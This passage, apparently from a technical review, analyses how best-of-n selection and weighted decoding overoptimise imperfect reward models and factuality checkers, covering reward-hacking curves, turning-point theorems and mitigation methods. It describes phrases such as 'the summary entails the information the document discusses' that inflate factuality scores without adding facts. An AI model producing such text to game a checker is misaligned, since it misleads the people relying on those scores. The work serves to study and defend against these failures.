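with natural logarithms. To derive this, rank every answer the generator might give by score, and let u be the share of its output that scores lower. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n samples has density n·uⁿ⁻¹, which piles up near 1. The divergence is the average logarithm of that density, or log n + (n − 1) times the average of log u, and for the best of n that average is −1/n. When answers tie, the divergence is smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. In the three-answer case the divergence never exceeds log 20, about 3.0, however large n becomes.

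The bound on divergence is 0.19 for n = 2, 1.40 for n = 10, 3.62 for n = 100 and 5.91 for n = 1,000. It grows slowly, which can make best-of-n look safer than it is. Pinsker's inequality limits the change in any event's probability to √(K/2), where K is the divergence. The chance of a true answer can therefore change by at most 31 percentage points at n = 2 and 56 at n = 4. From n = 20 the limit exceeds 100 points and no longer restricts the change. The limit also allows decreases as well as increases, so it never guarantees an improvement.

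Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is among the n samples, so it multiplies an answer's probability by at most n. If the answers that the verifier scores too highly make up one in 10,000 of the generator's outputs, best-of-16 returns one of them at most 0.16% of the time.

### The measured curves

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) measured this effect early on, using best-of-n with up to 2,048 candidate summaries. It selected summaries either by ROUGE, which counts words shared with a human-written summary, or by reward models trained on human preferences. Selecting by ROUGE gave worse summaries than selecting by the reward models, and quality began to decline with far fewer candidates.

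The standard curves come from Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels at every value of n would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters in place of human labellers. They trained smaller reward models, with three million to three billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of answers labelled by this "gold" model. They then used a small model to select the best of n answers and scored the selected answers with the gold model. As n grew, the gold score rose and later fell, while the small model's score kept rising.

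The gold score followed a simple formula. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gain over unselected answers is

R(d) = d · (α − γ·d)

where α sets how fast the gain starts and γ how fast overoptimisation eats into it. (The paper writes β for γ.) The gain peaks at d = α/2γ and disappears at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

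Small changes in γ move the peak a long way. With the invented values α = 1 and γ = 0.3, the peak comes at about n = 43, and lowering γ to 0.2 moves it to about n = 1,400. After the peak, answer quality declines slowly as n grows. With γ = 0.3, the selected answers stay better than unselected ones until n reaches about 180,000. Quality falls much faster in the three-answer example because its verifier has one large error at the top of its range.

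With larger reward models, the gold score peaked higher and at a greater divergence from the original model. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger generator gained less from selection because it started from a higher level, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same divergence as a smaller generator's. Gao and colleagues warn against using divergence to compare different methods, since reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for a similar gain.

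Random noise in the score does not explain the fall. If accuracy and error are independent and both follow a bell curve, the expected gain in accuracy is a fixed share of the gain in score:

variance of accuracy / (variance of accuracy + variance of error)

With equal variances, half of every increase in the score is a real gain in accuracy, so accuracy never falls. Accuracy falls only if the errors are worse among the highest-scoring answers than elsewhere. Gao and colleagues think this happens because strong selection picks answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

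Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and they drew 8,192 answers for each of 128 prompts. As they increased the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, the gold gain at the best n grew in line with the square root of log M, so more data helped, but with sharply diminishing returns. In their theoretical model, the optimal divergence grows like the logarithm of the number of comparisons relevant to the prompt. Since the divergence of best-of-n is about log n − 1, a verifier with ten times as much relevant training data should support a pool about ten times as large.

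### Averages and extremes

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model best-of-n as succeeding when the highest-scoring correct answer in the pool outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Going from one candidate to two helps if a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one more than half the time. With many candidates, the result depends only on the upper ends of the two score distributions.

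This limits what an AUC can predict. It measures how often correct answers outscore incorrect ones across the whole range of scores, which predicts the effect of adding a second candidate fairly directly but the effect of adding a hundredth hardly at all. An AUC that pools answers to many prompts can mislead even about the second candidate, because it also rises when the classifier scores answers to easy prompts above answers to hard ones. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) makes this point about judges in general, noting that best-of-n depends on how well a judge ranks answers to the same prompt and that overall agreement can hide poor ranking within a prompt.

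If both kinds of answer have bell-shaped scores, accuracy first rises and later falls when correct answers have the higher mean, μ꜀, but incorrect answers have the larger standard deviation, σ_w. The incorrect maximum catches up at roughly

n* = exp( (μ꜀ − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ꜀)²) )

Suppose the means differ by 1 and the correct answers have a standard deviation of 1. Then n* is about 7 if the incorrect answers have a standard deviation of 1.5, about 260 if it is 1.3, and about 270,000 if it is 1.2. The formula is approximate, and inaccurate for small pools, but it shows why two verifiers with similar averages can behave very differently. One may be past its peak at n = 16, while the other improves at every practical pool size.

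Yano and colleagues tested recent reward models on mathematics and programming problems, with 10,000 answers to each problem from each generator. Correct answers had higher mean scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. As the pool of answers grew, accuracy rose steadily in some settings and levelled off or fell in others. They propose a stopping rule that needs no labels. As candidates arrive, the rule fits two bell curves to their scores, assumes that the higher one contains the correct answers, and stops sampling once the pool exceeds the estimated n*. With a reward model especially prone to overoptimisation, the rule saved computation and improved accuracy on the datasets where larger pools had reduced it. It did not help where accuracy was still rising.

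The rule assumes that the higher-scoring cluster is the correct one, which is a problem for factual questions. If the verifier scores a common misconception above the truth, the rule will treat the misconception as correct. Yano and colleagues list cases where incorrect answers have higher average scores among those that need more work.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, reach a similar conclusion from the verifier's average error. Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the score on ordinary answers. For scores between 0 and 1, they prove that best-of-N falls short of a good strategy by at most about

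C · log(1/ε) / N + √N · ε

where C is larger when the generator rarely produces the good answers. The first term shrinks as the pool grows and becomes more likely to contain a good answer. The second grows because a small average error can hide a large rare one. A verifier with ε = 0.05 could be exactly right on 99 answers in 100 and wrong by 0.5 on the other. A pool of 100 contains at least one such answer 63% of the time.

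Huang and colleagues also prove that the √N growth occurs in some cases, so a low average error cannot rule out a peak. They constructed those cases for the proof, so the result doesn't show that every imperfect verifier has one.

### A theorem about the turning point

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) formally defines the effect. The definition covers methods with a strength setting θ, such as n, where raising θ raises both the expected proxy score and the divergence from the generator. Reward hacking occurs if some value θ† gives a higher expected true reward than every larger θ. The largest such value is the hacking threshold, the point at which to stop raising θ.

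Their main theorem has three conditions:

- When θ rises, the new density divided by the old one must increase with the score, so that stronger selection always favours higher scores.
- The rate at which the logarithm of the density changes with θ must also increase with the score.
- The true reward must be bounded and non-negative.

Best-of-n meets the conditions on the density. Raising the number of candidates from n₁ to n₂ multiplies the density at u by (n₂/n₁) · u^(n₂−n₁), which increases with u. The rate in the second condition is 1/n + log u, which also increases with u. The theorem therefore implies that the expected true reward either moves in only one direction as n grows or has exactly one turning point.

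The theorem allows steady improvement, despite its title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking". The paper distinguishes four patterns by how true reward changes with the score at the bottom and top of the score range. If true reward rises at both ends, selection always helps. If it rises at the bottom and falls at the top, stronger selection helps at first and then hurts. If it falls at the bottom and rises at the top, true reward declines at first and later recovers. If it falls at both ends, any selection does harm.

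The theorem is too broad as stated, because the accuracy of best-of-n can have two turning points as n grows even when all three conditions hold. Suppose that answers scoring below the median are true 20% of the time, answers between the median and the 90th percentile are always true, answers between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles are never true, and answers in the top 0.1% are always true. Best-of-n then gives a true answer 50% of the time at n = 1, 63% at n = 3, 5% at n = 50 and 99% at n = 5,000. The theorem's conclusion is safe if the accuracy of answers changes direction only once as their score rises, which is plausible for many verifiers but needs checking.

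Khalaf and colleagues use the theorem to justify HedgeTune, a procedure for finding the threshold. It takes a sample of answers with both proxy scores and true rewards, converts the proxy scores to percentiles, and solves for the n at which a slight increase would leave the expected true reward unchanged. For soft best-of-n, the randomised version of best-of-n in the first section, true reward and proxy score have zero covariance at this threshold among the answers the system selects. Below the threshold, answers with higher scores still tend to be better.

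One test used 60,000 answers to a single prompt and a proxy that equaled the true reward except among the top scorers, where the relationship was reversed. When the reversal affected only the top 5%, well-tuned soft selection earned about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around n = 50 onward. A second test used small reward models, trained on labels from a larger preference model, to score 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. Where the true reward rose and then fell as selection grew stronger, tuning n or β recovered the peak.

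HedgeTune needs true rewards, which for factual accuracy means fact-checked answers. These must include enough high-scoring answers to measure accuracy at the top of the score range, but 1,000 ordinary answers contain only about one from the top 0.1%. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that a stronger but more expensive model could supply the labels. The procedure would then find the point where that model's ratings peak, and the model could no longer serve as a held-out judge. Using a single n for all prompts is also a compromise, since a verifier may be reliable on capital cities but poor on drug doses.

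### Distrusting unusual answers

Pessimistic methods address the same problem by discounting high scores when there is reason to doubt them. InferenceTimePessimism, the version by Huang and colleagues, limits how much any score can count. It weights each answer by its score minus a cutoff, or by zero if the score is below the cutoff, and samples in proportion to the generator's probability times that weight. A caution setting determines the cutoff.

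In the three-answer case, a cutoff of 0.10 eliminates B and gives A and C weights of 0.60 and 0.85. Because A was originally ten times as likely as C, the system returns A 88% of the time, compared with at most 74% under exponential tilting. The choice of cutoff still matters, since only C remains at 0.70 or above.

For a fixed level of caution, the pessimistic method's guarantee still holds as N grows, while best-of-N's gets worse. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic method's accuracy did not show this decline. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) object that the pessimistic method is too conservative because it holds back every unusual answer, whether or not the score is wrong about it. They say it seldom beats best-of-N with a well-chosen N.

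Their own method, "caution", subtracts a separate penalty from each answer's score. They train a small network on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal state partway through its computation. On familiar kinds of answer the prediction is accurate, and on unfamiliar ones it tends to be worse. The system returns the answer with the highest value of

score − λ · (prediction error)²

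where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The generator was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, and the network learned only from answers to GSM8K training problems. The other two collections, harder mathematics (MATH-500) and varied reasoning puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard), therefore test it on unfamiliar prompts. Each pair of figures below gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Chosen by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
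|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3, then 71.5 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 17.3, then 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3, then 80.3 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 22.9, then 22.1 |
| Both (caution) | 82.6, then 81.1 | 12.3, then 10.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, caution removed most of the decline. Its accuracy fell 1.5 points after the peak, contrary to the paper's text, which says it rose throughout. The reward model's accuracy fell nearly eight points. The reported improvements of 4.2% and 15.5% are relative, and the larger one compares caution at its best N with the reward model at its worst. At N = 512 for both, the difference is 9.6 percentage points.

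The penalty alone (the middle row) ignores the reward model's score, yet it beat the combination on both unfamiliar collections and came within about a point of it on GSM8K. This is harder to reconcile with the idea that the penalty corrects a useful score, and it means that much of the gain comes from choosing typical answers. In one of the paper's examples, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry and Raymond does half as much, but the answer gives Raymond 50 pounds, which is half of David's 100. The reward model ranked this answer first out of 1,000. With the penalty it dropped to 996th, which Yu and colleagues think is probably because it ignored the required answer format.

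Yu and colleagues also found that a more accurate prediction network worked less well, probably because it predicted the reward model's state accurately even for strange answers. The penalty measures unfamiliarity, which is only sometimes a sign of error. A popular misconception in ordinary wording would receive almost no penalty, while a correct but obscure fact might receive a large one. The penalty should help most with rare, odd-looking answers that a verifier wrongly rates highly, and least with the self-consistent errors that Tan and colleagues found in larger models.

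### When more selection only helps

If a verifier ranks every answer correctly, answer quality does not peak and then fall as the number of candidates, N, grows. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that such a verifier is the best possible selector at any N, even if its scores are badly off.

A verifier that only accepts or rejects answers can also prevent a decline in accuracy, if the system picks at random among the accepted answers. With the error rates used earlier for sentence filtering (90% of true statements accepted and 20% of false ones), accuracy rises from 50% towards 82% as n grows and levels off there. Larger pools cannot push the choice towards the verifier's worst mistakes, because all accepted answers count equally. For the same reason, the system cannot prefer a clearly supported answer to one that barely passed. On questions where the verifier accepts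 false answers at a higher rate than true ones, accuracy falls as n grows.

For most verifiers, stronger selection lowers accuracy in practice only if the peak falls within the range of n in use. Candidates cost money, and the experiments on factual text described earlier used between five and 100. If accuracy starts to fall only among the top 0.1% of scores, best-of-10 reaches that region 1% of the time, and the developer may never see a decline. The same verifier could make answers less accurate in a system that searches thousands of continuations, or with a generator that makes the mistake the verifier overrates once in 20 answers instead of once in 1,000.

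Little is known about how often this happens with factuality classifiers. The curves from Gao, Khalaf, Aouad and their colleagues measure agreement with a preference model, and those from Yano, Huang, Yu and their colleagues measure correct answers to mathematics, programming and reasoning problems. The closest link to factual questions is a footnote in which Gao and colleagues mention similar-looking curves for WebGPT, whose reward model also predicted preferences. The tests of ESIM described earlier were too small to reveal a peak. GopherCite's large gain at n = 64 was in plausibility and support by quotations, so it does not show where truthfulness peaked.

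## Errors the classifiers miss and wording they reward

To find false answers with high scores, some researchers edit a text and measure how much its score changes, while others use a metric to select from ordinary outputs and then count the errors in the selected ones.

### Word overlap with the source

A false sentence can reuse almost every word of its source. Suppose an article says "Percy Shelley encouraged Mary Shelley to expand the story into a novel" and a summary swaps the two names. The summary is now false, but ten of its eleven pairs of neighbouring words still occur in the article. The true paraphrase "At Percy's urging, Mary turned her tale into a full-length book" shares only one of its ten pairs. A classifier that relies on overlap will rank the false sentence above the true one, as four of the five entailment models in the 2019 reranking study did in the example of the house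 "built for inspection".

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) measured how a claim's word overlap with its source document affects factuality checkers. They tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-3.5 Turbo and three versions of MiniCheck on eleven collections of claims that people had labelled as supported or unsupported by a document. They sorted the claims by the share of word pairs that also occur in the document. In summaries and long answers to questions, the checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. They were also more likely to reject a supported claim when its wording differed from the document's.

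Filtering increases the share of remaining errors that are of the kinds the checker often misses. Suppose half of a generator's false claims copy the source closely and half do not, and the checker misses 50% of the close copies and 20% of the others (the 20% figure is invented). Close copies then make up 71% of the false claims that get through.

In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) examined how much of a factuality score could come from such surface features alone. They tested six metrics for summaries. QuestEval is the question-answering metric from the reranking experiments, SummaC-Conv uses an entailment model, and UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck are models trained for the task. The sixth, ChatGPT-DA, prompts GPT-4 for a rating. For comparison, they trained a small neural network on features such as the word pairs and names a summary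 shares with its source, the proportion of new words, and the summary's length relative to the source. The network's training and test summaries came from different datasets.

This network identified inconsistent summaries of documents about as well as QuestEval, SummaC-Conv and UniEval, and it did better than they did on summaries of dialogues. It did worse than AlignScore, MiniCheck and GPT-4. When Ramprasad and Wallace retrained it to predict each metric's score instead of the human label, its predictions correlated moderately to strongly with the actual scores. The correlation was weakest for UniEval and GPT-4.

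These correlations cannot establish that the metrics use overlap. Overlap correlates with accuracy in these datasets, so it would partly predict even a perfect checker's scores. Ramprasad and Wallace raised the same caveat and then edited the summaries directly.

### Phrases that raise the score

The study started with summaries that people had found inconsistent with the source, each paired with a minimally corrected version. A good metric should score the corrected version higher. The study also used GPT-4 to make changes that should not affect the score, such as paraphrasing the summary or adding an irrelevant sentence from the source.

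In a further test, researchers looked for wording that was unusually common in the top fifth of summaries by each metric's score, and found the fragment "the document discusses". They added a sentence of their own affirming the summary's accuracy, such as "The summary entails the information the document discusses." Neither the fragment nor the sentence reports any fact from the source.

| Metric | Errors corrected | Irrelevant source sentence added | Stock phrase appended |
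|---|---|---|---|
| QuestEval | No change | Large rise | Almost no change |
| SummaC-Conv | Small rise at most | Large rise | Rise |
| UniEval | Small rise | Similar to a correction | Rise |
| AlignScore | Clear rise | Similar to a correction | Rise |
| MiniCheck | Clear rise | Less than a correction | Rise |
| ChatGPT-DA (GPT-4) | Clear rise | Less than a correction | Fall |

Replacing a summary with a stock phrase raised the score by over 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck. Appending the phrase to the summary added 0.10 to 0.15, about as much as correcting the summary's errors did. On 115 summaries from known systems, replacing the summary with a stock phrase raised these scores three to eight times as much as moving from a small language model to a large one.

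The paper's individual examples, which Ramprasad and Wallace picked for their effect, help explain the rise. The last column below is calculated from their figures.

| Metric | Original sentence | Phrase alone | Both together | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.005 | 0.98 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| UniEval | 0.48 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| AlignScore | 0.33 | 0.93 | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.26 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.63 |

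For MiniCheck and UniEval, the combined score equals the average of the two sentences' scores, so the phrase may have raised the mean without changing the false sentence's low score. Scoring a summary by its lowest-scoring sentence would remove that advantage. For AlignScore and SummaC-Conv, the combined score is well above the average, so averaging alone doesn't explain the phrase's effect in those two examples.

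Averaging also partly explains why adding a sentence from the source raises the score. If one of two sentences is false, adding a true third raises the share of supported sentences from a half to two thirds. Ramprasad and Wallace count this rise as a flaw because the edit corrects nothing, but a metric of factual precision is supposed to rise when the share of supported sentences does.

Stock phrases didn't raise QuestEval's scores, but neither did corrections, so its stability is little reason to use it. GPT-4's stability is more useful because corrections did raise its scores. When asked to explain its ratings, GPT-4 several times identified the phrase as misleading. But replacing the whole summary with a hedged sentence about differing interpretations still raised its score. Empty text doesn't always raise scores, since a general remark that complex topics need "a multifaceted approach",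 with no mention of the summary or the document, lowered the score on every metric.

### What selection can find without intent

Ramprasad and Wallace added the phrases deliberately, whereas reranking can only choose among outputs the summariser generates. If a summariser never vouches for its own summaries, the effect of that sentence on MiniCheck does not matter when reranking its output.

The fragment "the document discusses" came from summaries that already scored well. A verifier that rewards it will favour candidates that contain it, even if nobody intends this. The 2024 experiments did not measure how often that happens. Weighted decoding can go further than reranking, because it can build up rewarded sentences that the generator would rarely produce in ordinary sampling.

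*Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Amrhein and Sennrich, 2022) uses a metric called COMET to choose among ordinary samples. COMET measures translation quality, not factual accuracy. It takes a source sentence, a translation and a reference translation, and predicts the rating a person would give. The experiment is still relevant to factuality classifiers because it also selects text using a learned score that stands in for human judgement. Wrong numbers in the selected translations are also easy to count without using COMET.

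They trained models to translate between German and English and drew 100 translations of each sentence. With no reference translation available at decode time, the method compares every sample with all the others. It picks the translation h with the highest value of

(1/100) · Σⱼ u(x, h, hⱼ)

where x is the source sentence, hⱼ is the jth sample and u is the metric. The winner is the translation most like the rest of the pool, according to the metric. One source sentence said that a musician called Green left a band in 1970. The version that COMET selected said 1980.

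For comparison, Amrhein and Sennrich also selected translations with BLEU and chrF++, simpler metrics that count matching sequences of words or characters. They then used a program to compare the numbers in each translation with those in the source, and checked every mismatch in the selected translations by hand. The F1 columns give the program's agreement score out of 100. Human reference translations scored only about 93, because a correct translation may turn "15" into "fifteen".

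| Translation chosen by | Genuine number errors | F1, German to English | F1, English to German |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 4.4% | 93.9 | 91.4 |
| chrF++ | 4.6% | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| COMET, 2020 version | 7.2% | 90.3 | 89.1 |
| COMET, 2021 version | 16.6% | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| COMET, 2020 version retrained | | 92.7 | 90.2 |
| Beam search, no metric | | 95.9 | 95.7 |

Choosing outputs with the newer COMET left more than three times as many wrong numbers as choosing from the same samples with the simpler metrics, BLEU and chrF++. The pattern was similar for people's names. Beam search, which used no metric, had the best agreement on numbers. The comparison doesn't include the error rate of a single random sample, so it's unclear whether COMET led to more number errors than picking a sample at random or only removed fewer errors than BLEU and chrF++ did.

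To see why the wrong numbers survived, Amrhein and Sennrich changed one detail at a time in human translations into English. Replacing one digit lowered the 2020 version's score by 0.024 on average. Replacing one letter in an ordinary noun lowered it by 0.270, about eleven times as much, although a reader can usually understand a misspelled word but has no way to spot a wrong year. The scores of two human translations of the same sentence differed by 0.111 on average, so a translation with the wrong year can outscore a correct one if its wording is slightly better.

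This also explains an earlier result that seems to contradict theirs, in which COMET mostly scored a correct translation higher than one with swapped numbers. When a human translation is compared with a flawed one, even a small penalty for the wrong number can be enough to rank the human translation first. A real candidate pool seldom contains a perfect translation, and its candidates differ in many ways at once. Tests that alter one detail of a good answer can therefore make a verifier look safer than it will be in reranking.

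Part of the 2021 version's weakness came from the selection method. When Amrhein and Sennrich selected the sample closest to real reference translations, its F1 rose to 91.4 into English and 86.0 into German, while the 2020 version's hardly changed. The study covered only COMET and one language pair, so these results are weak evidence about other languages or metrics.

Retraining COMET only partly fixed the problem. The researchers added about 61,000 translations with deliberately damaged numbers and names to its 640,000 training examples, and lowered the target score of each damaged one. With the largest penalty, average F1 on numbers rose from 89.7 to 91.4, which closed somewhat more than half of the gap to chrF++ (92.3) and BLEU (92.6). Adding more damaged text did not improve the results further. Substituting a digit still lowered the score less than substituting a letter in a noun.

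The retrained versions agreed with human ratings of translation systems almost exactly as well as the original did, with the average correlation changing by no more than about 0.006. A developer comparing the versions on that standard test could not have told that one of them was much better at numbers, because the test averages over whole systems and few sentences depend on a digit.

BLEU and chrF++ did better here because they match text literally, so a wrong digit breaks the match. Literal matching also has gaps. For example, LettucePrevent's rule missed numbers written as words.

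### New tasks and subjects

A classifier learns from texts that particular generators wrote about particular subjects. In *SHAM-Bench*, released in October, Huang and Lane (2026) tested how well detectors cope when the texts, generators and subjects change. They converted six datasets with human-marked errors, 6,461 examples in total, to one format and ran seven detectors on them. The table gives each detector's F1 score, from 0 to 1, for marking the exact words that are wrong. The first two detectors were trained on RAGTruth's training data, while GPT-5-mini was prompted with reasoning on.

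| Test set | RAGTruth detector | LettuceDetect | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, RAGTruth | 0.835 | 0.695 | 0.541 |
| Summaries, FaithBench | 0.323 | 0.307 | 0.387 |
| Summaries, Zhou | 0.357 | 0.559 | 0.514 |
| Answers, RAGTruth | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.603 |
| Answers, FAVABench | 0.327 | 0.242 | 0.260 |
| Answers, Mu-SHROOM | 0.435 | 0.463 | 0.642 |

On summaries, the RAGTruth detector scored 0.835 on its own dataset but only 0.323 on FaithBench, which has the same task but different articles, generators and annotators. It still came first when averaged over the benchmark's six tasks, with 0.518 against 0.498 for GPT-5-mini. But the detector's average is inflated because two of the six tasks consist entirely of RAGTruth examples.

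The size of the fall is hard to interpret because the datasets contain very different amounts of error. Annotators marked 3% of the words in RAGTruth's summaries and 47% in Zhou's, which mostly come from systems older than today's language models. SHAM-Bench also averages F1 over answers, and a detector apparently gets full marks for flagging nothing in an answer without errors. A cautious detector therefore scores well on RAGTruth partly because it flags little.

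GPT-5-mini was not trained on any of these datasets, so comparing the RAGTruth detector with it roughly controls for their difficulty. The detector scored 0.29 higher than GPT-5-mini on RAGTruth summaries, but 0.06 lower on FaithBench and 0.16 lower on Zhou. FaithBench is hard for detectors in general, which explains part of the detector's drop there. The loss of its lead over GPT-5-mini is better evidence than the drop itself that much of the detector's skill was specific to its training data.

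Huang and Lane trace the pattern to how often errors occurred in the training data. The RAGTruth detector was trained on summaries with few errors and flags too little elsewhere. The PsiloQA detector was trained on examples of which 96% contained errors. On answers based on a supplied document, where annotators marked only 4% of the words, it scored 0.072 because it flagged far too much. A system that rejects flagged text would let most errors through if it used the RAGTruth detector, while using PsiloQA would make it throw away sound sentences and keep asking for new ones.

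A change of format can have the same effect. AlignScore, which works on whole sentences, scored about 0.70 on summaries and 0.29 on text generated from structured records. Only a quarter of the sentences it flagged in the record-based text contained an error. Huang and Lane think its training data included no such records.

*Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization* (Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein, 2025) repeated the rewording tests on long documents and found that several metrics did poorly on legal text. GPT-4o rewrote summaries of science fiction stories, human rights judgments and computer science papers without changing the meaning. AlignScore dropped sharply for the reworded summaries of judgments. BARTScore, which rates a summary by how probable a language model finds it given the source, fell after nearly every kind of edit to the legal summaries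 but was fairly steady on the other texts. MiniCheck's scores barely changed, except when the rewrite expressed the same fact with a negation. Ramprasad and Wallace had found the same weakness in MiniCheck, UniEval and GPT-4. In reranking, a classifier with this weakness will penalise an accurate candidate for saying that a claim "was not rejected" instead of "was accepted".

Two checkers with similar overall accuracy can miss different errors. Godbole and Jia compared GPT-4 Turbo with the seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, and their average accuracies were within about a point of each other. On five of the fourteen test sets, fewer than half of the claims that either checker flagged as unsupported were flagged by both. On questions written by experts, GPT-4 Turbo accepted 68% of supported claims and caught 53% of unsupported ones, while MiniCheck's rates were nearly the reverse. Reranking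 with one checker would therefore leave different mistakes in the output than reranking with the other. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2025) compared hallucination metrics on text from 37 language models and found that the metrics often disagreed with people, and that using GPT-4 as a judge worked best overall.

Recent models with reasoning are more consistent across tasks. GPT-5-mini's scores varied least between SHAM-Bench's tasks, and reasoning raised its average from 0.425 to 0.498. Its marks at least partly overlapped with 75% of the passages that people had marked as wrong. Huang and Lane used GPT-5.4 to sort the 2,524 passages that GPT-5-mini missed, and it classified 64% as mistakes by the human annotators. Most of the rest were unsupported details and overgeneralisations, such as "critics disliked the novel" when the source says that some did.

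If GPT-5.4's sorting was right and the other human marks were correct, GPT-5-mini missed about 11% of the real errors instead of 25%. But the two models come from the same company, and Huang and Lane did not have people check the sorting. An error that both models overlook would be counted as the annotator's mistake.

### Where the error stands

A false statement can be easier or harder to catch depending on where it appears in an answer. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, March 2026) tested this using answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens written by Gemini 2.5. Each answer had two versions, one with a false statement inserted and the other with a similar true statement in the same place. Other pairs differed in harmful content instead. A judge succeeded if it preferred the version without the false or harmful content.

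Huang, He and colleagues ran the test on two judges, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and Skywork, an eight-billion-parameter reward model that gives an answer a single score. GPT-4o did well on short answers and worse on long ones, and it missed more errors in the middle than at the beginning or end. Skywork handled length better but was more accurate when the error came late. They suggest that Skywork is better at catching later errors because its training pairs share a prompt and differ only in the later part of the text.

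Skywork and GPT-4o are both general judges of answer quality, so a dedicated factuality classifier may behave differently, and GPT-4o is now an old model. If a verifier shares Skywork's pattern, reranking will tend to rank an answer with an early error higher than one with the same error at the end. Scoring each claim separately avoids this problem because the checker doesn't have to find the claim in a long text.

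The length of the source document also matters. Many classifiers can read only a few hundred words at a time, so they divide a long document into pieces, score the claim against each piece and keep the highest score. No single piece supports a claim that combines a fact from the first page with one from the last. Godbole and Jia isolated this effect by giving the same MiniCheck model either the whole document or pieces of about 500 words. With pieces, it judged claims to be supported 6% less often on average. Its verdict was most likely to change to "unsupported" when no single piece contained all the wording that matched the claim. Such a classifier can therefore steer a system away from sentences that combine facts from distant parts of a long document, even when those sentences are correct.

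### Errors in the source

All these tests treat the source as correct. If it isn't, even a classifier that works perfectly will reward the wrong text. Suppose a document misprints the date of Frankenstein as 1813. Based on its training, the generator gives the correct date, 1818, 80% of the time and copies 1813 the other 20%. An entailment model compares both dates with the document and scores 1818 at 0.05 and 1813 at 0.95. Steering with β = 2 multiplies the odds of the misprint by exp(2 × 0.9), about 6, and raises its share from 20% to 60%. At β = 5, its share reaches 96%.

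In this case the entailment model is correct that 1813 follows from the document. The error comes from using faithfulness as a proxy for truthfulness. More training on human labels would not correct it, because the annotators also judged whether a document supports a claim. A checker that accepted 1813 would be scored as correct on the collections that Godbole and Jia used.

A large language model can check a summary against its own knowledge as well as the source document, which could help or hurt. Ramprasad and Wallace had GPT-4 rate summaries once with the source and once without it, and the two sets of ratings had broadly similar distributions. They worry that GPT-4 relied on what it had learned in training even when it had the source. The similar distributions can't confirm this, because the ratings of individual summaries could still have changed. If the worry is justified, GPT-4 might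 catch the misprinted date of a famous novel, but it might also reject a summary that correctly reports a recent event because the source is newer than its training data.

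## Effects on fluency and copying

A system can raise its factuality score and still produce worse text. The wording may become odd or repetitive, or a summary may turn into a string of phrases copied from its source.

### Why heavy steering spoils prose

The generator's probabilities contain most of what it has learned about grammar and word choice. In weighted decoding, they count for less as the classifier's weight β grows. Suppose the generator puts 0.1% of its probability at each step on words that don't fit the sentence, and the classifier wrongly scores those words 0.5 higher than the words that do. Raising β then makes the decoder more likely to choose a word that doesn't fit.

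| β | Chance of an ill-fitting word at each step | Chance of at least one in 20 words |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 2% |
| 2 | 0.3% | 5% |
| 10 | 13% | 94% |

The table treats the steps as independent, which probably understates the damage. Each odd word becomes part of the prefix, so the generator continues from text unlike its training data. This makes both its next predictions and the classifier's scores less reliable.

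A common safeguard is to restrict the classifier to tokens that are already plausible under the generator. Harary and colleagues consider only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability, up to 20 per step for Llama models. This stops the classifier from promoting a very unlikely token, but the classifier can still favour the least natural of the plausible tokens at every step.

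### Perplexity and repetition

The usual automatic measure of fluency is perplexity. A language model, often a different one from the generator, reads the finished text and gives each token wᵢ a probability based on the tokens before it. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) · Σ log P(wᵢ))

If every token has a probability of 1/25, the perplexity is 25. Lower values mean more predictable text, but the values depend heavily on the scoring model. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) reports an average of 2.27 for a recent model's unsteered replies, but the same model wrote and scored them, so the figure is useful only for comparison with steered replies scored in the same way.

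Perplexity is an average, so it can hide a single bad word. If 19 tokens each have a probability of 1/10 and one has a probability of 1/100,000, the perplexity rises only from 10 to 16. Bad prose can also have low perplexity. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) cites work by Holtzman and colleagues showing that decoding for the most probable text often produces repetition, to which a language model assigns high probability.

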